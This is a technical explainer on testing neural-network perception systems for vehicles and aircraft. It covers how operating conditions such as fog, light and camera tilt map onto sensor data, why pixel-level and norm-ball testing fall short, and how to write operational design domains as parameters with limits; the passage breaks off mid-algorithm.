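# Testing perception systems across their operating conditions: from fog and camera angle to changes in sensor data

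## One change, two descriptions: operating conditions and sensor data

A perception system is software, today usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor data into statements about the scene, such as "pedestrian here". Cars, drones and farm machines use such systems. Before a manufacturer lets one brake or steer a vehicle, somebody has to test it across operating conditions to find out how much fog it can handle, at what hours it works, and how far the camera can tilt before the system fails.

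Engineers specify a perception system's operating conditions in physical terms, such as "visibility above 100 m" or "camera tilted by no more than one degree", but the software receives sensor data instead of these figures. A camera supplies an array of numbers. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, about 6.2 million in all, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. A lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, supplies a long list of distances and intensities, one pair for each echo. To test whether the system works under a specified condition, testers first have to work out how that condition affects these numbers.

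### Two domains

The operational domain is the set of real-world conditions that a system has to handle, described in human terms: weather, light, roads, other road users and the state of the sensor. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written specification of those conditions, with parameters and limits. An operating parameter is one measurable quantity in the ODD, such as visibility in metres. Carmakers mostly take their definition of the ODD from the standard SAE J3016. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) quote that definition in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* and describe it as a fairly high-level account of where a system should function. In its standard 34503, ISO (2023), the international standards body, distinguishes the ODD, which describes a vehicle's driving system, from the "target operational domain", which describes the place where that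 system will have to drive. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD will list everything that occurs in that place.

Regulators use the same human terms. The draft of the first global rules for fully automated driving required manufacturers to describe the ODD, including road types, weather and lighting, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A United Nations forum adopted the rules in June 2026. They also require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

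The data domain, by contrast, is the set of all arrays of numbers that the sensor could deliver to the system. Nobody can specify it in the same detail. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, point out that there are practically infinite combinations of pixels, so engineers have to specify the data at a higher level and rely on collected recordings for the small details. They also note that the data can shift while the world stays the same, as when a sensor ages, and that a change in the world shifts the data as well. They give the example of electric scooters. Once these appeared on the streets, cameras began to deliver kinds of images missing from many older collections of recordings, and a detector trained on those collections would generally class the riders as pedestrians.

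Some definitions combine operating conditions and sensor data. A draft of the standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, which *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) quotes, treats a network's domain as its possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment. This is a reasonable aim, but it is difficult to characterise inputs by those attributes.

### What fog does to an array

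A drop in visibility from 1,000 m to 100 m is an operational-domain perturbation, meaning a change described by an operating parameter. A driver could express it as one number.

In the image array, the fog makes millions of different changes. The car's own bonnet, 2 m from the lens, looks much as before. A pedestrian in a dark coat 50 m away becomes lighter, because the fog scatters daylight into the line of sight. A white van next to the pedestrian may well become duller. Both become closer to the grey of the fog, so the outlines that a detector relies on fade. A building at 300 m disappears. The size of the change at a pixel therefore depends on how far away the object it shows is, and the direction depends on whether that object was darker or brighter than the fog. An ordinary image doesn't contain distances, so anyone computing the change must get them from another source.

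A data-domain perturbation, by contrast, is a change stated directly in the sensor values. The usual example is random noise of the same strength on every pixel. It takes one line of code, and one number describes it completely. But unlike any weather, it affects the bonnet, the pedestrian and the building equally.

Noise can still represent real sensor conditions. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a study of driving models that combine vision and language, used weak noise (a standard deviation of 10) to represent the ordinary electronic noise of a camera chip and strong noise (70) to represent a chip amplifying a very dark scene. But no noise level corresponds to 100 m visibility, and the study computed its fog separately, from a physical model of scattering. It used a scattering coefficient of 0.3 for roughly 500 m of visibility and 0.7 for roughly 100 m. These figures are hard to reconcile, which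 suggests that assigning a visibility in metres to an image takes more care than it seems to. In the standard model, visibility is inversely proportional to the coefficient, so a fivefold drop in visibility should need a fivefold rise in the coefficient, but here it rises only about 2.3-fold.

Many of the perturbations in common use have no such link. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds from the literature, including zigzag lines, swapped colour channels and black rectangles. They tested 32 of them on two driver-assistance systems, and every one exposed failures, but they noted that many of the 32 do not represent any effect of weather. A failure under zigzag lines shows that the network is fragile in some way, but it doesn't help a fleet operator decide when to keep the cars off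 the road.

### The mapping between them

The link from one description to the other is a function, here called the mapping:

x' = g(x, θ)

Here x is a clean recording, θ (theta) is the value of one or more operating parameters, and x' is the altered sensor data that the system would have received under θ. A tester picks θ, computes x', runs the system on x', and compares the output with the correct answer.

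*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) writes out such a function for a camera that moves in front of a flat object, and follows one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign as the camera turns sideways from 0 to 10 degrees. As θ grew steadily, the pixel went from black to white to grey because it captured one part of the sign after another. The size of a change in the data is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in the world. A small turn of the camera can flip every pixel along a sharp edge, and a person comparing the two pictures might not notice.

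The choice of θ matters as much as the choice of g. *DeepCert* (2021), a method for checking image classifiers, simulates haze by mixing the image with a single haze colour. The parameter ε runs from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which leaves only the colour. This has the form of a mapping and is easy to compute. However, it assumes uniform haze, so the bonnet fades as much as the building, and ε is only a stand-in for density, not a measure of visibility in metres. If a detector fails at ε = 0.4, nobody can tell from that result how low visibility must be before the car should slow down.

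For some conditions, the mapping must also include randomness. Two pictures taken at the same rain rate have drops in different places, so the mapping has to choose the drops' positions at random, and the tester has to sample more than once. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, abandoned rain for a related reason. They described each condition as a blend between one clear and one degraded picture, and blending two fixed pictures could not capture the random part of their simulator's rain.

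Some changes also affect the label, which is the correct answer for an input. Fog leaves the pedestrian in the same place in the image, so the label for x is still right for x'. Such a change is label-preserving. (This becomes debatable in very thick fog, because eventually the data contain no trace of the pedestrian.) If the camera tilts, the pedestrian moves up or down in the image, and the label has to move too. Lambertenghi and colleagues left out shifts and rotations for a system that assigns a class to every pixel, because they would have had to distort the whole map of correct answers to match.

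A tester can compute an image from an operating condition, such as 100 m visibility, but can't identify the condition from the image alone. A washed-out image could come from fog, a greasy lens or a bad exposure setting.

### From pixel distance to stereo depth

Researchers came to this view of testing indirectly, through work on adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described these in 2013 as images deliberately altered, too slightly for a person to notice, in ways that made a network give the wrong answer. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, shows a car and a bus that networks no longer recognised after changes so faint that the slide had to magnify them. Work in this line measures a change by its distance in pixel values and typically uses a norm ball, the set of all arrays within a fixed numerical distance of a given one. Norm balls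 are suited to studying attacks meant to go unnoticed but poorly suited to studying weather because, as Ghalan and colleagues remark, a ball large enough to contain a night-time version of an image also contains images that no camera can form.

A second line of work studied how networks handle images degraded by ordinary causes rather than by an attacker. The best-known example is the 2018 benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, which applies generic corruptions such as noise and blur at graded severity levels. These corruptions are closer than an attacker's changes to what happens to a camera, but their severity levels need not correspond to any physical unit.

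In the same year, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) tried to base image degradations on physics again in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*. The team, which included Koopman, worked on validating autonomous machines at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre. They chose detecting people as their safety-critical task and tested several of the best detectors of the day on images with common degradations. They also added two degradations of their own, haze and defocus, which used stereo image data. A near object shifts more than a far one between pictures taken by two side-by-side cameras, and a program can use this shift to compute the distance at each pixel. Haze can then thicken with distance, and defocus can blur each object according to its distance from the plane of focus.

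Both the ordinary and the depth-based changes produced cases where performance collapsed even though a person could barely see the difference. Pezzementi and colleagues expressed the damage as an increase in false alarms. A detector gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 and reports those above a threshold. If haze lowers a real person's score, the operator can lower the threshold to detect that person again, but the detector will then raise more false alarms on trees and posts. For one detector, MS-CNN, moderate blur and haze increased the number of false alarms per image that the operator would have to accept by three to five orders of magnitude. A detector that had raised one false alarm in 10,000 images would then raise between one in ten images and ten in every image, which would make it useless for a braking system. These figures come from the images with the largest change, so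 they illustrate how severe the effect can be but are a poor guide to the average.

The other finding is less dramatic but possibly more useful: in some cases, the team could predict how well a detector would withstand the depth-based changes without having the depth data. Where that holds, plain blur or haze is good enough for a first screening, and the tester can reserve the more demanding depth mapping for the systems that pass. Because the prediction worked only in some cases, a tester would have to confirm that it works for the detector in question before relying on it.

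Some ordinary tools now include depth-based haze. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*, part of an open-source toolkit for robustness tests, uses a depth map and an estimate of the sky's colour, and its documentation states that it does not model full atmospheric physics. The toolkit's general guide, NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, advises users to treat a bad result as a sign of possible sensitivity and to collect real data on that condition. Mild results on recorded data also call for caution. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested a set of 72 camera and lidar perturbations on recorded data, then on a vehicle's own computer, and then on a real vehicle. It found that results carried over poorly, and that changes that looked mild on recordings could still cause trouble when the system was driving.

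### A camera, a pedestrian and six parameters

Take a car with one forward-facing camera that must detect pedestrians 50 m away. Six operating parameters describe its conditions.

| Operating parameter | Unit | Main effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | metres | Distant things fade towards the colour of the fog |
| Illuminance (light falling on the scene) | lux | The picture darkens, or the camera amplifies it and adds noise |
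| Rain rate | millimetres per hour | Streaks, drops on the glass, reflections on the road |
| Camera pitch (tilt up or down) | degrees | The whole scene moves up or down |
| Vibration blur | pixels of smear during one exposure | Edges spread out along the direction of shaking |
| Pedestrian distance | metres | The figure shrinks in proportion as the distance grows |

The last parameter describes the scene and the others describe the weather, the light and the camera, but a test has to vary them together because they interact. Fog that barely obscures a pedestrian at 15 m may hide one at 50 m. A camera needs a longer exposure in the dark, so the same shaking blurs the image more. Even five levels for each parameter give 15,625 combinations.

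The procedure for testing this camera goes as follows.

1. Write down the operating conditions as parameters, with units and limits.
2. Build a mapping for each parameter, from a formula where the physics is simple enough and from a simulator or a generative model where it is not.
3. Check the altered data against the real condition. Looking right is not enough: Ghalan and colleagues fitted a fog formula that matched their simulator's fog fairly well, and their steering network still reacted far more strongly to the formula.
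4. Choose which combinations of levels to test.
5. Set the pass marks, then run the system and measure how often it misses pedestrians and how often it reports ones that are not there. The order matters, since a pass mark chosen after the results tends to land just below them.
6. Where the network is small enough, prove that it holds over a whole range of a parameter, including the values between the tested levels.
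7. Search for failures that the six parameters leave out, which is where perturbations stated directly in the data become useful again.
8. State which conditions the evidence covers and which remain open.

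## Why raw sensor data cannot be tested exhaustively

The most direct way to test a pedestrian detector would be to ignore the operating conditions and check its answer for every array of numbers its camera could deliver. The data domain is finite, so the test would eventually end, but a short calculation shows why nobody attempts it.

### Counting the images

Many image networks take a small picture of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 values. Each can take any of 256 levels, whatever the others are, so the number of possible images is

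256^150,528 ≈ 10^362,507,

which is roughly a 1 followed by 362,507 zeros. For a camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the exponent itself is about 15 million. Smaller pictures don't help much. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, found that people could still name more than 80% of scenes in colour pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, and that recognition dropped quickly below that size. Even at 32 by 32 there are 10^7,400 possible images. By their estimate, a person sees about 10^11 frames in a hundred years.

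A tester might try only the images closest to one photograph, in which each of its 150,528 values stays the same, rises by one grey level or falls by one. There are 3^150,528 ≈ 10^71,820 such images (slightly fewer if some values are already 0 or 255), and a person couldn't tell any of them from the original.

No computer could run this many tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre processor, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion simple operations per second. Together that is about 3 × 10^22 operations per second. Even if each test took only one operation, when a real network needs billions, all these chips would take 17 days to work through the one-level variants of a patch of 4 by 5 pixels, and about 650,000 years for a patch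 of 5 by 5. Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations since it began. That would be enough for a patch of 9 by 9 pixels but not for one of 10 by 10. The whole picture has 50,176 pixels.

### Why random sampling does not help

Random sampling can estimate the share of all possible image arrays on which a detector fails, but that share is no use for judging whether the detector is safe to use in a car. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible arrays, just as pollsters can question a thousand people instead of a whole country. Ten thousand arrays drawn at random would give a decent estimate, even with 10^362,507 to draw from.

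Almost every possible array of pixel values looks like static, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly resemble each other and independently drawn values don't. For just the top ten rows to look like overcast sky, all 6,720 values would have to fall within ten levels of a given light grey, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10^7,300. No random sample will ever contain a street or a pedestrian, so a detector that never reports anything would get a perfect score. Networks do behave oddly on such inputs. *SINVAD* (2020), a method for generating test images, cites a noise-like picture that a network classified with high confidence as a cheetah, but no working camera on a road would produce that picture.

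Drawing only realistic images requires a rule for telling them apart from the rest. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which covers runway detection from a landing aircraft, defines the images it needs as all those that comply with the ODD. Deciding whether an image belongs to this set involves checking flight and weather records, or looking for recognisable features such as the shape of the runway. The definition is sensible, but it doesn't provide a formula in pixel values that a program could use to list the images.

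The closest thing to such a formula is a density model, a network that learns from many real images and then assigns a likelihood p(x) to any array x. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) uses E(x) = −log p(x), which is low for images the model rates as likely and high for the others. Real photographs span a broad range of E, with sparse, simple scenes at the low end and dense, textured ones at the high end. A cut-off on E could therefore reject real pictures of hedges and crowds. Fog removes texture, so a foggy street would presumably have a lower E than the same street in clear air, and E would be little use for estimating how often fog occurs.

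In practice, testers draw from recordings, so the result depends on what they recorded. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%; another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both calculations are correct, but the test sets contain different proportions of cats and dogs. With the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7%. The measured accuracy of a pedestrian detector depends in the same way on the proportions of clear days and foggy nights in the recordings.

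### Fog lies outside the norm ball

Researchers on adversarial examples avoid the problem of realism by staying close to a real picture. They choose a photograph x and a radius ε and consider every array x' with

‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for a distance, most commonly the largest change to any single value, so ε = 4 means that no value changes by more than four grey levels. A network F is locally robust at x if F(x') = F(x) for every x' in this ball. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the original reasoning behind this choice was that a change smaller than the precision of the pixels cannot alter what the picture shows, so the correct answer must stay the same.

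The reasoning is sound within its limits, and networks fail the test badly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four image classifiers trained specifically on attacked pictures. The best of them classified 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 62.3% when an attacker could change each value by up to four levels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 30 such classifiers, which averaged 73.1% on ordinary photographs and 46.7% under attack. On ordinary photographs, they scored an average of 8.5 points lower than the same designs with normal training.

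Suppose a camera records a pedestrian's dark coat at grey level 30 in clear air, and fog replaces three-quarters of the coat's light with its own grey of 200. The pixel's value becomes 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 200, or about 158, a change of 128 levels, but the correct answer is still "pedestrian".

Enlarging the ball until it includes the foggy picture doesn't work. At a radius of 128, the ball around any picture contains a uniform grey frame with every value at 128. That frame is therefore in both the ball around a street with a pedestrian and the ball around the same street without one, so local robustness at this radius would require the detector to output both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" for it.

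The limit applies much earlier. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, state the condition that pictures with different correct answers must lie at least 2ε apart. If the pedestrian's coat is at level 30 and the pavement behind it is at level 130, and no other pixel of the pedestrian differs more from its background, removing the pedestrian changes no value by more than 100 levels. The radius then can't exceed 50, and the fog is far outside that radius.

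Other ways of measuring distance have the same problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of all changes. It shows two alterations of a photograph of a tennis ball, a nearly invisible one of size 24.3 and a smaller one, of size 23.2, that removes the ball. Conversely, *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) rotated, scaled and shifted every test picture in a standard collection. None of the results fell within the usual distance limits (norm balls) around the originals, although people would see the same objects.

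The pixel distance between an original image and an altered one is also a poor guide to how likely the alteration is. Fog that changes a pixel by 128 levels occurs on ordinary autumn mornings. An adversarial pattern that changes pixels by four levels normally has to be computed for the specific network, and random noise of the same strength seldom degrades the network's output as much.

The evidence is against using robustness in the ball as a stand-in for robustness in fog. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that training on attacked pictures helped networks against noise and many kinds of blur but hurt them in fog and low contrast. Under the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.66% with normal training and 55.29% with training on attacked pictures. The suggested explanation is that noise mostly changes fine detail, so a network trained to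 resist it comes to depend on gradual changes of brightness across the picture, which fog and low contrast disturb. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports the same losses in severe fog and contrast. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which training on attacked pictures did improve robustness to other kinds of change, but a tester can't assume that it will. DeepCert also found that ranking networks by pixel distance and ranking them by haze gave different orders.

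### The case for testing in the data domain

Tests stated in sensor values still have advantages. To simulate fog, testers must first identify fog as a condition to test, and they also need distance data. A norm-ball test needs only an image and a radius. The same program can test a car camera or an X-ray machine, and its user doesn't need to know anything about weather or anatomy.

The norm ball is also defined exactly. A program can check whether any value differs by more than four, but not whether two images look the same to a person. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning between two arbitrary images. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool it and the classifier at the same time. A mathematical proof about a network needs a precisely defined set, such as the norm ball. The tools also work on better-chosen sets. For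 example, researchers have described rotations by their angle and put the norm ball around the angle instead of the pixels.

Testers can find failures in a space this large, even though they can't rule them out. A ball of radius four around a 224 by 224 picture contains about 10^143,640 arrays. An attack searches it by computing which direction to move each value to increase the network's error most, taking a small step, and repeating. In the figures that Reznik and colleagues list, a hundred such steps lowered the best classifier's accuracy from 79.7% to 63.9%. Surviving an attack is much weaker evidence than failing one. Their weakest classifier scored 46.5% under the hundred-step attack and 42.2% under a stronger set of attacks, so at least 43 of the 1,000 test pictures withstood the first but failed under the second.

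Perhaps the best argument for such a search is that it can expose weaknesses no one thought to name, such as sensitivity to a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, which no ODD lists. Mangal and colleagues reason that if a meaningless pattern changes the output, the network must be relying on something meaningless. They compare the network to a classifier that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. They also report the usual objection, that norm balls are both too weak and too strong a model of an attacker. Real attackers can put stickers on a stop sign, which changes some pixels by far more than four levels, and few of them can set every pixel at will. Mangal and colleagues respond by treating robustness in the ball as a minimal requirement. That seems right for a system that someone might attack, as long as nobody assumes that meeting this requirement is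 enough.

Reznik and colleagues tested how far the minimum extends. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of hardened classifiers gave opposite answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two. The classifiers agreed with the people about half the time, as they had to, because exactly one of two opposite answers matches any given person's choice. A more informative test used 17 other hardened classifiers that had played no part in making the images. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

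### From pixels to 15,625 cells

Varying one physical parameter, instead of changing every pixel freely, leaves far fewer cases to test. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, considered rotating a picture of 299 by 299 pixels by anything from −2 to 2 degrees. That range contains infinitely many angles, but pixels sit at whole-number positions, so the result changes only when the angle is large enough to move some pixel to the next position. Testing at most 95,496 angles therefore gives an answer that holds for the whole range. Across 12 properties, such as stability under rotation or a change of brightness, they could verify about 32% of the test pictures on average, and they found thousands of failures. The guarantee covers the pictures computed by their rotation function, but a camera that physically tilts records new light and may produce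 a slightly different picture.

For the car camera, six parameters at five levels each give 5^6 = 15,625 cells. A cell is one combination of ranges, such as visibility of 100 to 200 m with light rain at night and a range for each remaining parameter. A computer can run one picture from every cell in minutes. A team on a test track that tested one cell an hour, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost eight years, even if the right weather always came when needed. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) points out that the number of cells is the product of the numbers of levels, so it rises exponentially with the number of parameters. Four more parameters would bring it to 9.8 million, so testers look for ways to run only some of the cells.

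After this reduction, each cell still contains many different inputs. One picture from a cell can show a child in a yellow raincoat in front of a white wall, while another from the same cell shows a man in black pushing a bicycle past a hedge. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) describes such unnamed properties as coordinates that nobody can specify and that therefore fluctuate randomly. Even when the car is parked and nothing in the street moves, the camera's electronic noise shifts values by about one level from frame to frame. For a full-size image, changing values by at most one level gives about 10^2,968,076 variants, all in the same cell, so the variation within a cell is practically unlimited.

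A cell can therefore pass and still contain failures. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, found an example in the planner, the software that uses the detected objects to plan a car's path. They searched in a driving simulator for detection errors that left the detector's score very high but made the planner break a driving rule, for example by causing a collision. They found such errors for both planners they tested. The failures were isolated points in the space of the planner's inputs, so evenly spaced tests could easily miss them.

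Making the cells smaller reduces variation only in the properties that define them. Wiesbrock proposes a stopping rule, the uniformity hypothesis, under which testers keep dividing the operational domain until they can assume that the system performs equally well throughout each cell. They can partly check this assumption by splitting the pictures in a cell by another property, such as clothing. If the detector misses dark coats far more often than light ones, the cell was too coarse, and clothing belongs on the list of parameters.

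## Writing the operating conditions down as parameters with limits

To arrive at 15,625 cells, someone must already have chosen six parameters and five levels for each. That choice deserves at least as much care as the tests, because no cell will include a condition left off the list. If nobody lists camera shake, the detector may pass every test and still miss pedestrians when cobblestones shake the camera.

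To list the parameters, a team starts from an established taxonomy of operating conditions, adds whatever can go wrong with its sensor, and gives each parameter a unit and a range. It then records which values can't occur together and which conditions the system doesn't have to handle.

### Starting from a published taxonomy

For road vehicles, the usual starting point is ISO 34503, which groups operating conditions under three headings. Scenery covers everything that stays in place, including roads, junctions, signs, traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, illumination, radio connectivity and particulates (fog, dust and smoke). Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

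The standard also sets a format for statements that include a condition, exclude it or allow it only in certain circumstances. A city council buying a driverless shuttle service can write its requirements in this format, and a manufacturer can describe its vehicle the same way, so that the two can be compared. The council and the manufacturer choose the limits themselves, and the standard contains no test procedures for the individual conditions.

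Much of this comes from an earlier British document, BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), known as PAS 1883. BSI withdrew it in March 2025. Its replacement, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard, so PAS 1883 is no longer a separate taxonomy.

A general taxonomy is never detailed enough for a particular system. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, a study led by Volkswagen, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) took part of the ISO taxonomy and added concepts from their development work, for a total of 232. These include 55 road markings, 12 kinds of weather and 42 "trigger conditions", such as signs that have become hard to read. They distinguish these triggers from the ones in ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. The ISO 21448 triggers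 depend on the system. A low sun may blind one camera and hardly affect another, so a taxonomy for all vehicles can't contain that information.

### The aircraft's domain and the network's domain

Aviation keeps two lists of operating conditions. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of the machine-learning part. In the car industry, "ODD" refers to the conditions of the whole vehicle (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*), so engineers from the two industries can easily misunderstand each other.

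The network's list of parameters refines the system's. Under EASA's guidance, developers trace each network parameter to the corresponding system parameter, if there is one, and then add parameters that matter only to the sensor. EASA's examples include a camera's brightness and contrast, and blur from vibration. The network's ranges may be narrower than the system's, for instance if the network can't handle weather in which the aircraft is still allowed to fly. In exceptional cases they may be wider, because training on harsher conditions can improve performance within the system's limits.

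Keeping both lists reveals gaps between the conditions the system must handle and those the network can handle. Suppose a car has to drive in visibility down to 100 m, but its camera network works only down to 200 m. Something else, such as a radar or a lower speed, then has to cover the range from 100 to 200 m. With a single list, a team could raise the limit to 200 m, and the documents would no longer show the gap. This is tempting because EASA allows developers to stop refining the network's ODD once the network meets its performance requirements. Stopping there seems acceptable only if the system's limits have not changed.

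EASA wants experts to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies, and wants data sets that cover the domain completely, but it doesn't prescribe how to write the list. Werner and colleagues of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a table based on the ISO format. Each row names an attribute, marks it as included or excluded, and gives a value and a unit. For the network's list, they add a column for the distribution of the values and another for the sensor that supplies them. Together, the included rows cover every combination of their values. Anything missing from the table, such as windscreen wipers in a car camera's list, is assumed to have no effect on the system, and developers have to check that assumption.

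In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) argued for starting from the data when defining operating conditions in aviation, whereas road-vehicle developers mostly start from driving scenarios. Starting from the data makes sense because a list of operating conditions for a neural network must also specify which data to collect.

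EASA's concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) says it expects evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask applicants where this domain ends and what the system should not be used for.

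### What can happen to the camera

A taxonomy of roads and weather contains little about sensor problems such as dirty lenses. For these, engineers can use a parameter diagram, or P-diagram, which shows a product's intended input and output and lists everything that can disturb the product. These disturbances are called noise factors, although most are unrelated to random pixel noise. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier list of thirty noise factors for car cameras, sorted into five groups.

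| Group | Examples for a car camera |
|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | A lens slightly out of line with the chip, impurities in the glass |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, a mount loosened by years of vibration |
| Usage | Scratches, dirt, a knock that shifts the camera |
| Environment | Darkness, extreme temperature, too much light for the chip |
| System interaction | Distortion by the curved windscreen, an unstable power supply |

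The grouping is useful because it shows what a test with a single new camera will miss. Such a test can't reveal differences between one camera and the next, or any effect of age. (NRTK, the open-source toolkit, has its own table of risk factors, which can serve as a cross-check.)

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave out factors that only slow the camera down or make it drop frames, since these don't change what a picture contains. Their table keeps 22 factors. Each has two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high", and some have a note on dependencies. They then combine the states within each of five groups, which gives 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations. Dependencies reduce only the third group, which would otherwise have 144. Combining all five groups would still give about 81 million cases.

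The work is a position paper, and its expert consultation is only illustrative, so the states are placeholders. But a real team could easily make the mistake found in one of them, where a lens scratch is "low" if the perception system can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection. A test is supposed to find out which scratches the detector tolerates, but under these definitions it can never fail on a "low" scratch, because any scratch that impairs detection is "high". Using the scratch's width in millimetres, or the share of the lens it covers, would avoid this circular definition.

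### Common mistakes

Vague wording is probably the most common problem. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes requirements for autonomous systems as often incomplete, subjective or untestable. For example, "works in light rain" sets no clear limit, because American weather observers call rain light up to about 2.5 mm per hour, while a test engineer may be thinking of drizzle. Judging the rain from recordings doesn't help much, because the same rain leaves longer streaks at longer exposures.

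The specification has to state the averaging time for rainfall as well as the unit. If 10 mm of rain falls in ten minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is 10 mm per hour, but the camera was operating in rain of 60 mm per hour during those ten minutes. The scope of BSI's new guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time.

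Another mistake is to include parameters that don't affect the sensor data. Radio connectivity belongs in the ODD of a car, but it doesn't change a camera image, so the mapping would return the clean recording whatever the signal strength. Fog does change the image, although an ordinary camera doesn't measure visibility. Werner and colleagues would keep such a parameter in the list and make sure that data collectors record it, even if the network never receives it as an input. Air temperature is a less clear case. A street may look the same at 5 °C and at 25 °C, but Shahbeigi and colleagues include extreme temperature among the factors that alter pixels. For testing the detector, chip temperature would be a better parameter than air temperature.

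Teams also sometimes list one cause twice. If "fog density" and "visibility" are separate parameters, a fifth of all cells might combine the densest fog with the clearest view, or come close to it. Darkness and shaking are a less obvious case. The camera needs a longer exposure in the dark, so the same shaking causes more blur. If the blur parameter is the smear in pixels, it already includes this effect. A mapping for darkness that adds its own vibration blur would then apply the effect twice and make the detector look worse than it is.

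When two parameters have separate causes but limit each other, the list needs a rule linking them. For example, it doesn't snow at 30 °C. EASA's guidance allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. The rule has to distinguish conditions that often occur together from conditions that never occur apart. Shahbeigi and colleagues note that lens scratches co-occur with obstructions such as dirt, but their grid includes a case with a light scratch and no obstruction. That case is possible, so the note must describe a tendency. A tester who treated it as a strict rule would remove every scratched but clean lens from the tests.

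### Deriving the limits from recorded data

Experts may not know all these dependencies, particularly for weather. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead derive the permitted region from records of past operation. Each record lists parameter values, such as speed and altitude, and is one point in a space with one dimension per parameter.

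The simplest way to turn such points into a region is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all of them. For two parameters, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. The hull handles dependencies between parameters badly. If a car has recorded dry days at 30 °C and heavy snow at −5 °C, the hull also contains the unrealistic combination of moderate snow at 12 °C.

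The DLR method puts a smooth hill on every point instead. The hill of record i has height 1 at the recorded values xᵢ and falls off with distance:

aᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((xₖ − xᵢₖ) / wᵢₖ)²).

Here k runs over the parameters, and wᵢₖ is the width of the hill along parameter k. A formula combines the hills into one score between 0 and 1 for any condition x:

A(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) (1 − a₂(x)) … (1 − a_N(x)).

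If two records each give a condition a score of 0.5 and all other records are too far away to matter, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Split the records into those inside the intended domain and, if there are any, those known to lie outside it. Set some of the inside records aside.
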